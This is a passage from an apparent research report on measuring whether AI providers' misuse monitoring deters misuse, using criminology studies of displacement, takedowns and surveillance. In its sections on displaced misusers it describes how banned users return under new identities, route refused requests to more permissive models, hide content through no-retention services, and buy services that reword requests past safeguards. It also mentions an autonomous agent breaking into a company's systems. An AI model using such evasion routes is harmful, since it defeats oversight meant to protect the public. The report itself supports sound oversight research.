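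Thieves moving away from the guards cannot explain all of the rise in thefts on the near blocks. That rise was about 13 thefts a month, while all the guarded blocks together had only about four a month before the attack. Donohue and colleagues use "displacement" loosely, for any rise caused by being close to a guarded block, and they suggest other causes. More than a third of the roughly 200 officers in one neighbourhood, Oncé, had to leave their normal work for guard duty. The authorities also banned parking outside the protected buildings, which may have moved cars as well as thieves to the next street.

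The original study also does badly on a placebo test. Donohue and colleagues took only the data from before the attack and pretended that the guards had arrived at the end of June. They still found a "deterrent effect" that was significant at the 10% level. But their own comparison is also fragile. Ten of the 21 guarded blocks in their matched sample are in Oncé, where only six far blocks were similar enough to use for comparison. They say that the data don't support a firm conclusion, which seems right.

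A rival chatbot that anyone can open in another tab is like a near block, because misusers could easily switch to it. A study of AI monitoring would do better with at least two comparison groups, including one that misusers couldn't easily switch to, such as a product available only to companies under contract. If the estimated effect of monitoring differs depending on which group is used, the monitoring has probably affected at least one of them.

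### Adverts and takedowns against paid attacks

Online crime is a closer parallel. "Booters" are websites that charge $10 to $20 a month to carry out denial-of-service attacks, which flood a victim's internet connection with traffic until it fails. The customers need little skill, and the police believe that many are minors, often trying to knock an opponent out of an online game.

From late December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency paid Google to show adverts to people in the UK who searched for booters, which are services that sell denial-of-service attacks. The adverts warned that such attacks are illegal. In *Booting the Booters*, Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2019) compared attacks on British and American internet addresses. They counted the attacks with decoy machines that the booters unknowingly used, so a change in police effort could not distort the figures.

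| Slope of the trend in attacks | UK | US |
|---|---|---|
| January to December 2017 | 3.2 | 5.3 |
| While the adverts ran | −0.1 | 6.8 |

Growth in Britain stopped. The British slope fell by 3.3 while the American slope rose by 1.5, a difference of 4.8. In percentage terms, the American slope rose by 28%. The same percentage rise in Britain implies a slope of 4.1 without the adverts, so the adverts reduced it by 4.2.

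This is the most encouraging result for anyone who hopes that monitoring notices deter, because an advert can't block an attack or take away an account. But it doesn't show that people feared detection. Many booter users wrongly believed that the attacks were legal, so the adverts may have worked by correcting that belief. Other events in Britain in those months may also have had an effect. A court sentenced a young man over one booter in December, and in April police shut down another, Webstresser, after which 250 of its British users were due to get visits or warnings. Collier and colleagues also observed only the victims' locations, so they had to assume that people mostly attack others in their own country.

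They describe the reduction as lasting. But attacks on British addresses jumped after August 2018 and then began to grow again. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) says that the effect disappeared soon after the adverts stopped. Police forces elsewhere in Europe later ran similar adverts, with mixed results.

Collier and colleagues also studied takedowns, in which police seize the booters' websites. These affected many countries at once, leaving no clean comparison group, so the researchers compared attacks with a forecast based on earlier trends and seasonal patterns, a method called interrupted time series. Attacks fell 32% for ten weeks after an FBI operation in December 2018, and 30% for thirteen weeks after a large hacking forum closed its booter section. After the Webstresser takedown, attacks fell 21% overall for three weeks, but attacks on the Netherlands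 rose 146%, which the researchers attributed to revenge on the Dutch police.

Collier and colleagues' method makes these effects look somewhat more certain than they are. They first looked for periods when attacks dropped well below the forecast, then matched the five they found to events from a list of about a dozen. With that many events in under three years, some drops would fall near an event by chance. Takedowns also remove the service itself, so even a drop caused by a takedown need not involve deterrence.

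Vu and colleagues examined a larger campaign. In December 2022 police seized 49 web addresses belonging to 48 booters, about half of those operating, and in May 2023 they seized 13 more. The first wave cut attacks by 20% to 40% for about six weeks at most, and the second had no clear effect. Of the 48 booters in the first wave, 25 came back, half of them within 19 hours.

Attacks often dip around Christmas even without a takedown, so Vu and colleagues used Christmas 2021, when there was none, as a placebo. The table converts their published coefficients into percentages for four sources of data. The Netscout figures cover only the type of attack most associated with booters.

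| Source of the attack counts | Takedown, December 2022 | Placebo, Christmas 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch (decoy machines) | −39% | −37% |
| AmpPot (decoy machines) | −43% | +24% (not significant) |
| Netscout (a network security company) | −16% | −18% |
| Booters' own counters | −13% | −9% (not significant) |

In two of the four sources, the model estimates almost the same fall in a year without a takedown as in 2022. Vu and colleagues still think the takedown had some effect, because all four sources show a significant fall in 2022, but they treat their estimate as an upper limit. A study with only the Hopscotch data and no placebo year would have reported a 39% effect.

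This campaign also tried to change perceived risk. The National Crime Agency set up fake booters that warned people who registered, and announced this in March 2023. In the few forum posts that mention the agency, Vu and colleagues found more fear of arrest than five years earlier, but attacks had recovered by then. The posts come from people who stayed on the forum, so they provide little evidence about anyone who had quit, but they suggest that more fear among users doesn't guarantee less crime.

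### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT is a natural experiment involving a chatbot, although it changed access rather than monitoring. The country's data protection authority announced the ban on 31 March 2023 over privacy concerns and lifted it about four weeks later. Economists used the ban to study how much programmers relied on ChatGPT.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, in Italy, Austria and France. They reported that in the first two working days after Italy banned ChatGPT, Italian users who listed an employer or other organisation were about 50% less likely to release a finished version of a program. Three other measures of activity showed no significant change for these users, and no measure changed significantly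 for users without an affiliation.

A year later, Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced the paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which used more than 36,000 people, added Spain to the comparison group and changed the measures of output. It found no significant effect on output overall. Less experienced programmers became more productive, and were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two days of the ban. An event-study plot showed no sign that the groups had diverged earlier, but it covered only four days before the ban. Two placebo tests, one set the weekend before the ban and the other before Easter 2022, found almost no effect. *Beyond Code* (2025), another study of the same ban, estimated an immediate 8.7% fall in productivity.

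Estimates of this one ban's effect were a halving, no overall change, and a fall of about a tenth, mostly because the researchers measured different things in different people. The first two estimates come from the same pair of economists. Misuse can be measured in at least as many ways as programming, and anyone who studies a change in monitoring will also have to choose what to measure and in whom.

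The ban is more informative about evasion. To estimate what would have happened in Italy without it, Kreitmeir and Raschky used a synthetic control, a combination of other EU countries built to match Italy's earlier path. On the first working day of the ban, Italian searches for VPNs, which can make a user appear to be in another country, rose by 52 points on a 100-point scale. They largely subsided within three days, perhaps because people had found what they needed. Use of Tor bridges, which are hard-to-block entry points to an anonymity network, was about 9% higher over the week.

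*Beyond Code* points out that some of the people it counts as banned still had ChatGPT, which shrinks the estimated effect. If losing access reduced output by 10% and three in ten people got around the ban, the measured fall would be only 7%. The bias would be worse in a study that compared countries with and without monitoring. A misuser with a VPN would disappear from the monitored country's figures and could appear in the comparison group's, so evasion would look like deterrence. Grouping users by the country of their payment card or verified identity would help for users who have one.

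### Lawful use as a second outcome

A study that counts only misuse would miss any chilling effect on lawful users, making heavy monitoring look harmless. The best-known evidence of this effect comes from June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed that the US National Security Agency was collecting vast amounts of data on internet use.

Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, studied 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects that the US Department of Homeland Security associates with terrorism, such as dirty bombs and suicide attacks. Together they had more than 81 million views between January 2012 and August 2014. According to The Next Web (2016), the articles drew between 2.2 and 3 million views a month before the revelations and fewer than 2 million afterward. Penney fitted separate trend lines to the two periods and measured the sudden change between them, which The Signpost's *The chilling effect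 of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017) reports as an immediate drop of over 30%. Penney also asked 415 people to rate how sensitive each subject was. Citizen Lab's *Chilling Effects* (2016) reports that views fell more for the subjects rated most sensitive, as one would expect if readers were afraid.

Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker had earlier studied Google searches for sensitive terms after the same revelations. According to the Signpost, they estimated a fall of 5%. Google publishes only relative search volumes, whereas Wikipedia publishes actual views, but a sixfold gap between the estimates still needs explaining. The effect may depend heavily on the terms and the website, or one of the estimates may include the effect of something other than fear.

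There are reasons to doubt the larger one. The Signpost notes that Penney's data covered only desktop computers, at a time when readers were moving to phones. A gradual shift like that would change the slope of the trend more than it would cause a sudden drop, and Penney ran the same analysis on Wikipedia as a whole to check for general changes in traffic. The influence of news is harder to rule out. An article reposted by Strategic Study India (2016) suggests that stories about surveillance may have distracted people from terrorism. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 probably also raised interest in these subjects just before the revelations, so readership might have dropped that summer anyway. A stronger test would have compared articles on subjects that were equally in the news but differed in how nervous people felt about reading them.

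No one seems to have published a comparable before-and-after study of chatbot users. The experiment with freelancers in the previous section doesn't show how many people would stop asking a chatbot about their health or their politics.

A provider could measure whether a monitoring notice deters lawful use as well as misuse by tracking three kinds of request. Suppose that after the notice, recipe requests fall by 5%, lawful questions about sensitive subjects by 15%, and attempted fraud by 30%. The fall in recipe requests is the estimate of the general decline in traffic. If there were 1,000 fraud attempts and a million lawful sensitive questions a month before the notice, it prevented about 250 fraud attempts (950 expected, 700 observed) and suppressed about 100,000 lawful questions (950,000 expected, 850,000 observed). Whenever lawful users greatly outnumber misusers, even a small percentage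 effect on lawful users can involve far more people. Whether the notice is worthwhile depends on how harmful the 250 fraud attempts would have been.

### Changes in AI policy that could be studied

Several recent changes have a date and at least a rough comparison group.

| Change | Date | Possible comparison | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI begins asking organisations to verify their identity before using some advanced models in their own software | April 2025 | Older models without the check | Some misusers can't pass the check, so misuse may fall without deterrence |
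| A US court orders OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise delete | May 2025 | ChatGPT Enterprise, which the order did not cover | Business users differ from the public |
| xAI limits image editing with its Grok model | January 2026 | Other companies' image tools | Mostly blocking |
| Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only to vetted organisations | June 2026 | Fable 5, which it released to the public | Vetting keeps out most potential misusers |
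| Anthropic keeps all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days | June 2026 | Its Opus and Sonnet models | A new model has no "before" period |
| The press reports that OpenAI banned people who asked about poisons but did not tell the police | July 2026 | Questions about poisons on other chatbots | Their users read the news too, and it may provoke curiosity |
| OpenAI discloses more than 200 police referrals | October 2026 | Misuse that OpenAI rarely refers, such as spam | New limits on violent chats arrived at about the same time |
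| ChatGPT begins warning people who seek child abuse material | November 2026 | Other prohibited requests that get an ordinary refusal | The warning comes with a 24-hour pause, which is removal |

The court order looks the most useful because it changed how long OpenAI kept conversations without changing the model or its filters, and it got a good deal of press coverage. OpenAI's duty to keep new conversations ended in September 2025. If the order deterred people, misuse should have fallen after May and risen again once they learned that deletion had resumed. A new model or a seasonal dip is unlikely to produce both changes on the right dates. The effect may have been tiny, though, because the court wanted the records for a copyright case and users had little reason to expect anyone to search them for crimes.

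None of the companies appears to have published the number of misuse attempts before and after any of these changes. Ban counts can't replace those figures (see the section on measuring misuse). Grok is a partial exception because it posted many of its edited images on X, where outsiders could count them. Such a count would show whether the limits worked, but not whether anyone was deterred.

New laws also provide dated changes, and they often apply in one state or country but not in its neighbours. However, they may also change how hard companies look for misuse. De Mello Barreto (2025), in *Balancing Safety and Privacy*, warns that a company required to report the misuse it finds may choose to find less. Recorded misuse would then fall where the law applied and stay the same elsewhere, and researchers using a difference-in-differences design would mistake the fall for deterrence, although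 only the company's behaviour had changed.

Providers could create much better natural experiments with little extra effort. A company that plans to extend monitoring to thirty countries over a year could choose the order at random. Countries still waiting for monitoring would then serve as a comparison for those that already have it. The company would need to run the same classifier, without changes, in every country from several months before the first start date, and to avoid releasing a new model in only some of the countries.

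## Checking whether misuse moved elsewhere

Even a perfect estimate of how much misuse fell on one service is not enough to determine whether misuse fell overall, because the people who left may be making the same requests of another company's model. Monitoring can also reduce misuse in places it doesn't cover. Its total effect can therefore be smaller or larger than the effect measured on the monitored service.

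### Where misuse can go

Criminologists classify displacement by what the offender changes.

| What changes | In ordinary crime | In misuse of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Place | A burglar moves to the next street | The misuser goes to another provider, to a product with less logging, or to a model on their own computer |
| Time | A thief waits for the patrol to leave | The misuser stops after a notice and starts again when attention fades |
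| Target | A thief picks cars without alarms | A fraudster picks victims who are less likely to complain |
| Method | A burglar learns to disable alarms | The misuser opens a new account, buys a stolen access key, or goes back to search engines and hired help |
| Offence | A robber turns to shoplifting | Someone who wanted to write malware sells stolen passwords instead |
| Offender | A new dealer takes over a street corner | A scam company gives a banned employee's work to a colleague |

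A provider has some chance of detecting a misuser who opens a new account, because the requests still reach its own computers. If the misuser switches to a rival or downloads a model, the provider sees only that the requests have stopped, as it would if the person had given up.

The opposite of displacement is a diffusion of benefits, in which crime also falls in places that the prevention measure didn't cover. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement*, this happens partly because offenders are unsure how far the extra risk extends, and partly because they overestimate how much effort the remaining opportunities would take. Someone who gets a warning from ChatGPT may assume, correctly, that Claude and Gemini are monitored too. News of OpenAI's police referrals could also have made users of other chatbots more careful.

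### Correcting the worked example

In the example from the section on natural experiments, attempts fell from 500 to 300 on a product that began monitoring and from 400 to 360 on an unmonitored one, which suggested that monitoring had prevented 150 attempts. But if some misusers moved from the first product to the second, the change on the second doesn't reliably show what would have happened on the first without monitoring.

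Suppose there is a third group that misusers could not easily join, such as customers of a product the company sells only under contract. Attempts there fell from 1,000 to 800, or 20%. If attempts on the other two products would also have fallen by 20% without monitoring, the correction is as follows (all numbers are invented).

| | Before | Expected after, without monitoring | Actual after | Difference |
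|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitored product | 500 | 400 | 300 | −100 |
| Unmonitored substitute | 400 | 320 | 360 | +40 |
| Both together | 900 | 720 | 660 | −60 |

Monitoring removed 100 attempts from the first product, but 40 of them moved to the second, so the net fall was 60. The first estimate of 150 was too high because it included those 40 attempts and another 50 that would have disappeared without monitoring. The 50 were included because the attempts that moved offset half of the general decline on the second product, which made that decline look smaller than it was.

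Diffusion causes the opposite error. If attempts on the second product had fallen to 300 instead of 360, monitoring would have prevented 100 attempts on the first product and 20 on the second. A researcher who used the second product as the comparison group would have expected attempts on the first to fall to 375 without monitoring, and would have credited monitoring with preventing only 75 attempts instead of 120.

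The 40 extra attempts do not prove displacement, because the second product may have released a better model that month and attracted misusers who had never used the first. Displacement is more likely if the increase began within days of the new monitoring, if it involved the same kinds of request, and if some of the accounts share a payment card or phone number with accounts that had become inactive. The table also shows 60 fewer attempts across the two products combined, but this does not mean that 60 people gave up, since some attempts may have moved to products that were not counted.

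### The weighted displacement quotient

Bowers and Johnson (2003), in *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects*, introduced a single number for this comparison, the weighted displacement quotient:

WDQ = (B₁ ÷ C₁ − B₀ ÷ C₀) ÷ (A₁ ÷ C₁ − A₀ ÷ C₀)

A is the number of attempts where monitoring began, B the number at the likely substitute, and C the number in the unaffected group. The 0 means before and the 1 means after. In the example,

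WDQ = (360/800 − 400/1,000) ÷ (300/800 − 500/1,000) = 0.05 ÷ (−0.125) = −0.4

The result means 40% of the attempts that disappeared from the monitored product moved to the substitute, which matches the 40 out of 100 in the table. A quotient of −1 would mean all of them had moved. Anything below −1 would mean the substitute had gained more attempts than the monitored product lost, so monitoring had increased the two products' combined misuse. A positive quotient indicates diffusion, as in the version of the example where the second product falls to 300 and the quotient is +0.2.

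The quotient makes sense only if misuse fell on the monitored product relative to the unaffected group. If misuse rose on both the monitored product and the substitute, the quotient would be positive, which looks like diffusion. A researcher should therefore calculate the denominator first and stop if it is not clearly negative.

The quotient also comes without a margin of error. Cahill (2011) used it in *Using the Weighted Displacement Quotient To Explore Crime Displacement* to study crime around five public housing sites during their reconstruction. She recommends it because anyone can calculate it, but only as a descriptive measure. In the invented example, if attempts are independent events, the 95% confidence interval for the number that moved runs from −19 to 90, where a negative number means diffusion. The data are therefore compatible with no displacement and with displacement that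 cancelled most of the gain. The interval for the net change runs from a fall of 166 to a rise of 32. Monitoring clearly reduced attempts on the first product, but these figures can't establish that it reduced the total.

A related measure, the weighted displacement difference, includes a statistical test, and ArcGIS's *Weighted Displacement Difference Tool Reference* describes software that calculates the measure. The method compares the monitored area with a control area, which should be of similar size because the method subtracts counts. In the example, attempts fell by 200 in both the monitored product and the much larger unaffected group, so subtraction would suggest that monitoring had no effect.

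Cahill measured crime in two rings around each site, reaching 1,000 and 2,000 feet, in case offenders had moved beyond the nearest streets. In Washington, the results consistently pointed to diffusion. In Milwaukee, they were mixed, and some indicated displacement. An AI study could treat the provider's other products as the inner ring and rival companies' chatbots as the outer one.

### How common displacement is

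Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed evaluations of measures that make a particular crime harder or riskier, such as better locks, lighting and cameras. The 102 evaluations contained 574 checks for displacement (crime moving elsewhere) or diffusion (crime also falling where the measure wasn't applied). Displacement appeared in 26% of the checks and diffusion in 27%. In the 13 studies with enough data to measure the overall effect, displacement to nearby places was on average smaller than the original reduction in crime.

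The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's published breakdown of 572 checks is less reassuring for AI, though people often cite this review to show that displacement is a minor problem.

| Kind of movement | Number of checks | Displacement found | Diffusion found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Offence | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |

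Diffusion was more common than displacement only for movement between places, which made up almost half of the checks. In the other 300 checks, displacement appeared in 28% and diffusion in 17%. Changing accounts or going back to older methods is more like the changes examined in those 300 checks than like a burglar's move to an unfamiliar street he has to walk to.

These percentages are also rough, and the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A* advises readers to use them as a general guide. Two reviewers recorded whether each result was "consistent with" displacement or diffusion, so a tiny shift counts as much as a large one. Offenders may also have moved to places or offenses that the studies did not measure. The Center gives the example of a switch to internet fraud, which is harder to detect.

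Still, the review is good evidence that not everyone who leaves will turn up elsewhere. When Sweden introduced new identification procedures for cheques, fraud fell greatly, with no sign that offenders moved to other likely crimes. In the 1980s, the criminologists Trevor Bennett and Richard Wright interviewed burglars and found that only 43% would look for another target if something stopped them from committing an offence.

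### Hidden and advertised car trackers

Two studies of the anti-theft device Lojack suggest that displacement depends on whether offenders can tell what is protected. Lojack is a small radio transmitter inside a car that police can track if the car is stolen.

In the United States, owners bought the device individually and nothing on the car revealed it. Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt studied its spread across American cities in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution* (1998). Car theft fell sharply in big cities after Lojack arrived, while other crimes changed little. Thieves could not avoid the protected cars, so every car became riskier to steal. Ayres and Levitt estimated that buyers received less than a tenth of the total benefit, and most of the rest went to other car owners.

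In Mexico, Ford fitted the device to certain new models in some states and publicised this, so thieves knew which cars to avoid and where. Marco Gonzalez-Navarro found in *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft* (2013) that the risk of theft for the protected cars fell by 48%, but some of the thefts moved to states where Ford had not introduced the device.

This is the clearest available comparison of secret and known monitoring, but the secrecy was only partial, because American thieves could know that Lojack existed without knowing which cars had it. The two studies also cover different countries and decades. Trackers lead the police to thieves and their workshops, so removing them, rather than deterrence, probably explains part of the fall in theft.

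An AI provider can do the equivalent of the American approach by announcing that staff may review conversations on any of its products, without revealing how they choose which conversations to review. If the provider announces extra monitoring of one named product, as Anthropic did when it began keeping all Fable traffic for 30 days, misusers know which product to avoid. Secrecy about coverage can't stop misusers from switching to a model they run on their own computer, because they know that no provider is reading those conversations.

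### Prescription monitoring and heroin

Displacement can also do more harm than the behaviour it replaces. Most American states set up databases of prescriptions for addictive drugs so that doctors and pharmacists could spot patients getting opioid painkillers from several doctors at once. Critics feared that people who lost their supply would turn to heroin.

Studies disagree on whether they did. A 2018 review by David Fink and colleagues found six studies of heroin overdoses, three of which reported an increase after states introduced the databases. Studies of the stricter laws, which require doctors to check the database before prescribing, also disagree. Bokyung Kim (2021) found that these laws increased deaths from heroin. Anca Grecu, Dhaval Dave and Henry Saffer (2019) found that they reduced abuse of prescription drugs, and that fewer people entered treatment for cocaine and marijuana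 too, which looks more like diffusion.

Researchers disagree partly because so much else changed at the time. In August 2010 the maker of OxyContin, a widely abused painkiller, replaced the pills with a version that was harder to crush and inject. William Evans, Ethan Lieber and Patrick Power (2019) concluded that heroin deaths then rose enough to cancel the fall in deaths from prescription opioids. Attributing all of that rise to the databases would greatly overstate the displacement they caused.

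The comparison with AI is loose, because addiction gives people an unusually strong reason to find a substitute, and a doctor who refuses a prescription blocks use rather than deterring it. But it shows that a study should measure how much harm the substitute causes as well as how many people switch to it.

### Misusers who moved or came back

AI companies have published many cases of misusers who changed accounts or models. The reason for the change matters because someone who moves after a ban or a refusal is reacting to being removed or blocked, and may not have been deterred by monitoring.

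Anthropic describes several cases in which users returned soon after being banned. In May 2026 it closed the accounts behind a platform that gave virologists access to Claude from countries where the company does not offer it. The operator was back within days, and within weeks was using subscriptions under new identities to develop the platform. When Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that it linked to the Chinese company Alibaba, the traffic quickly shifted to a second group. One person in Bangladesh used 29 accounts in turn to produce fake political news. A provider that counted each account as a different person would overestimate the number of misusers, and if it also assumed that each closed account had stopped one of them, it would overestimate the effect of its bans.

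Refusals also moved people to other models. The virology platform's developer built software that sent biology questions to more permissive models when Claude would refuse them. Researchers at Zhipu, another Chinese AI company, tried to use Fable to collect training material on hacking but gave up because its safeguards spoiled the results. They then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and a rival American company's best model, whose safeguards they judged to be weaker. Some of this activity moved from one Anthropic model to another, so a study of Fable alone would have counted the move as a success.

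Another feature of the virology platform comes closest to showing displacement caused by monitoring itself. The platform sent traffic through a service that retained no data, which Anthropic says was meant to hide the content. The operator evidently cared who could read the requests and chose a route with less monitoring rather than giving up. Anthropic does not assert that the scientists involved intended harm, so this is evidence of people avoiding scrutiny, but not necessarily of people planning an attack.

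People may use several models for reasons unrelated to monitoring. A network of dating apps that deceived its customers used Claude for conversation, a smaller model to suggest replies and a third to produce pictures. The returning Russian influence operation mentioned earlier, described in OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025), may have used other companies' tools because they were better at video. VPN use can also be unrelated to monitoring. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*, reports that OpenAI said the users had relied on VPNs to get around its restrictions, but OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in Russia, so they would have needed a VPN even if nobody reviewed their conversations.

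Research on criminal markets shows where else people can get AI help for misuse. *Malla* (Lin et al., 2024) examined 212 services that sold AI help for crimes such as phishing and malware. Some ran on models without safeguards, while others passed requests to well-known companies' models, worded to get past the safeguards. A buyer who leaves ChatGPT for one of the latter could still be using a monitored model without knowing it. Studies like this show that substitutes exist, but not how many buyers chose them because they feared monitoring.

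None of these sources can show how often misuse moves elsewhere after a warning or ban. Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable, and persistent people make more notable cases than people who quit after one warning. To estimate a rate, providers would have to follow everyone they warned or banned, including those who never reappeared.

### Models that people run themselves

Among the substitutes for a monitored model, open-weight models worry safety researchers most. Anyone can download the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and run the model themselves. The developer cannot read the conversations or close an account, and a skilled user can remove the built-in refusals. Anthropic found that a consultant had used Claude to build a phone surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service. The finished system ran on local models, so banning the consultant interrupted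 further development but did not affect the existing system.

Such models are more attractive the better they are. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) cites a July 2026 estimate from the UK AI Security Institute that the leading open-weight models performed about as well on its hacking tests as closed models from four to seven months earlier. In tests between January and September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. Some open-weight models were also much cheaper. At advertised prices, one long run against a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

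These figures concern hacking, and part of the evidence comes from only a few simulated networks. The gap may be larger or smaller for biology or fraud. The gap between release dates also doesn't measure how long a particular person needs to switch. The developer of Kimi K3, an open-weight model released in July 2026, recommends at least 64 specialised chips to run it, so most individuals could not run a private copy. They could use a smaller model or pay another company to run the large one, but that company might also monitor them.

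An incident in July 2026 showed how quickly a capable team can switch models. After an autonomous AI agent broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, investigating staff had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse. They first tried commercial models, which refused because the records contained real attack commands. The team then completed the analysis with GLM 5.2 on its own computers, which also kept sensitive material away from outside companies.

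The incident is weak evidence of how an amateur would react to a monitoring notice, because the defenders moved in response to blocking and were experts at a company that hosts models. It does show that a self-hosted model was good enough for demanding security work in mid-2026, and that blocking can displace lawful users. If many of them leave, the provider sees less legitimate work, and the share of misuse in the remaining traffic may rise even when the number of attempts doesn't.

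### Choosing which substitutes to watch

Researchers can't watch every model and every older method, so they have to decide in advance where would-be misusers would probably go. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing lists three predictors of displacement: how motivated offenders are, which alternatives they already know, and how close those alternatives are. People who offend for money tend to look for something that pays similarly well, while those who acted on an easy opportunity are more likely to stop.

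For AI, how close an alternative is depends on the user's skill and the effort of switching, not on physical distance. For someone who types questions into a chatbot, the nearest alternative is another free chatbot. A programmer whose software already connects to several models may only need to change one setting to switch. Past cases of misuse can give a provider clues about where users might go, because users sometimes mention other models or paste in code that connects to them. The table suggests where to look.

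| Substitute | Most likely users | What researchers could count | What they would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| New accounts on the same service | Banned users | Accounts that share a payment card, phone number or device | People who hide the connection well |
| The provider's other products | Users who know that one product has more monitoring | Attempts that the same unchanged classifier finds on each product | Customers whose conversations the provider doesn't keep |
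| Rival chatbots | Casual misusers and fraudsters | Attempts that a shared classifier finds at several companies | Companies that don't take part |
| Open-weight models | People with technical skill or money | Criminal cases, forum posts and interviews with offenders | Nearly all private use |
| Methods without AI | Fraudsters with an existing business | Losses that victims report | Whether AI played a part |

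Providers already exchange some of this information. After OpenAI told Anthropic about returning misusers on its platform, Anthropic found and removed an account that was mass-producing political posts in Kenya. Such tips help catch particular groups, but a study of displacement needs counts of all attempts, including those by people nobody has linked to an earlier case. Several companies could run the same classifier on their own traffic and give an independent researcher the weekly totals without sharing any conversations.

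Downloads of open-weight models are a poor measure of how much misuse has moved to private models. Most people who download them have lawful reasons, and a popular new release would hide any increase caused by monitoring elsewhere. It is more honest to give a range for the net fall in attempts. In the corrected example, 60 attempts are missing from both products. The net fall is 60 if none of them moved to private models, 30 if half did, and zero if all did. Interviews with convicted fraudsters might narrow the range, although people who got caught may differ from those who did not.

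### When a weaker substitute is a partial gain

Someone who leaves the most capable monitored model for a weaker one may be less able to do harm. Anthropic gives an example, though the cause was blocking rather than monitoring. A researcher outside the United States spent weeks using Claude to plan experiments on bird flu. Filters on the stronger models kept the work on Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of the company's weakest. Anthropic judged that the help they gave was mostly clerical and the uplift limited.

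A researcher can count a person's move to a weaker model as a gain only after comparing it with what would have happened if the person had stayed, including what the filters would have stopped. In an invented example, 1,000 people want to carry out a harmful project, and anyone the filters stop carries on without AI. Of those who try, 10% would succeed with the best model's help, 4% with a weaker open-weight model's help, and 1% with no model.

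| What the 1,000 people do | Number who succeed |
|---|---|
| Use the best model, which has no filters | 100 |
| Use the best model, whose filters stop 90% of them | 19 |
| Move to the weaker model, which has no filters | 40 |
| Carry on without any model | 10 |

If the best model had no filters, moving everyone to the weaker one would prevent 60 of the 90 successes that the best model adds. But if its filters stop 90% of people, the same move increases the number of successes from 19 to 40. Even if only half moved and the rest carried on without AI, 25 would succeed. With these numbers, moving everyone to the weaker model reduces successes only if more than a third of them would have got past the filters. The case for keeping people on the best model is weaker if those stopped by its filters would then download a model.

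The gain may also be temporary. If a project needs a fixed level of ability, and open-weight models reach that level four to seven months after the best closed ones, then avoiding the closed model delays a skilled person by roughly that long. Commey's model describes such delays with a simple formula. If someone finds an adequate substitute at a constant rate of λ (lambda) per year, the chance that they still have none after t years is

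e^(−λt)

Commey's illustrative value of λ for sophisticated adversaries is 0.95, which gives a 39% chance of having no substitute after one year and 15% after two. For low-skilled opportunists, λ may be close to zero, and most of them would still have no substitute. Commey applies the formula to people who lack access because a company restricts its model, but it can also describe a person who avoids a hosted model out of fear. Nobody has measured λ for either group. A study could start by asking people of different skill levels to find and set up a substitute model adequate for a harmless task, and recording how long each takes.

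## What reviews of surveillance show and how far they apply to AI

Anyone planning a trial of AI monitoring needs a rough idea of how large its effect might be. No such trials have been published, so the obvious place to look is research on older forms of surveillance. Criminologists have evaluated security cameras since the late 1970s and have combined the results in meta-analyses, which average the findings of many studies.

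### Turning counts into a common measure

Most camera evaluations provide four numbers: the crimes before and after in the area that got cameras, and the same for a comparison area. Welsh and Farrington (2008), in *Effects of Closed Circuit Television Surveillance on Crime*, combine the four into one ratio. In the invented example from the section on natural experiments, attempts fell from 500 to 300 on the monitored product and from 400 to 360 on the comparison product, so

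ratio = (500 × 360) ÷ (300 × 400) = 1.5

A ratio above 1 means the monitored group did better. A ratio of 1.5 is the same 33% fall as before, because 1 divided by 1.5 is 0.67. Many researchers call this ratio an odds ratio. David Wilson objects to the name in *The Relative Incident Rate Ratio Effect Size for Count-Based Impact Evaluations* (2022), because the numbers are counts of incidents, not odds.

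The usual formula for the standard error of the ratio's logarithm is

√(1/500 + 1/300 + 1/400 + 1/360) ≈ 0.10

The natural logarithm of 1.5 is 0.41. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors and converting back gives a 95% confidence interval of 18% to 46% for the fall.

That range is too narrow, because the formula assumes that incidents happen independently. As with the intrusions on decoy computers, one person may cause many incidents. The statistician Paul Marchant compares this to a trial of a cold remedy. If six patients sneeze 66 times, the researcher has six observations, not 66. Statisticians call the extra variation this causes overdispersion. They measure it by dividing the variance of the counts by their mean, which gives 1 if incidents are independent.

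Researchers dispute how large this factor is in crime data. Welsh and Farrington estimate it as 0.0008 × N + 1.2, where N is the number of crimes. In the example this gives about 1.5, which widens the range slightly, to a fall of between 15% and 48%. In *Failing To Measure Any Effect Of Increased Lighting On Crime*, Marchant calculated an average of 15 for the comparison areas in 13 street lighting studies. Welsh and Farrington had reported about 2, using a geometric mean, which a few tiny values can pull down sharply. With a factor of 15, the example's range would run from a 46% rise to a 69% fall, and we would learn almost nothing from the study.

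Marchant seems right about which average to use, but 15 is probably too high for this purpose. Three of the 13 cities account for most of that figure. The figure also includes citywide rises and falls in crime, which cancel out when both areas experience them. A provider can measure the variation in its own weekly counts before the monitoring changes, so it doesn't have to settle the argument. It can also count misusers instead of requests, which removes some of the problem.

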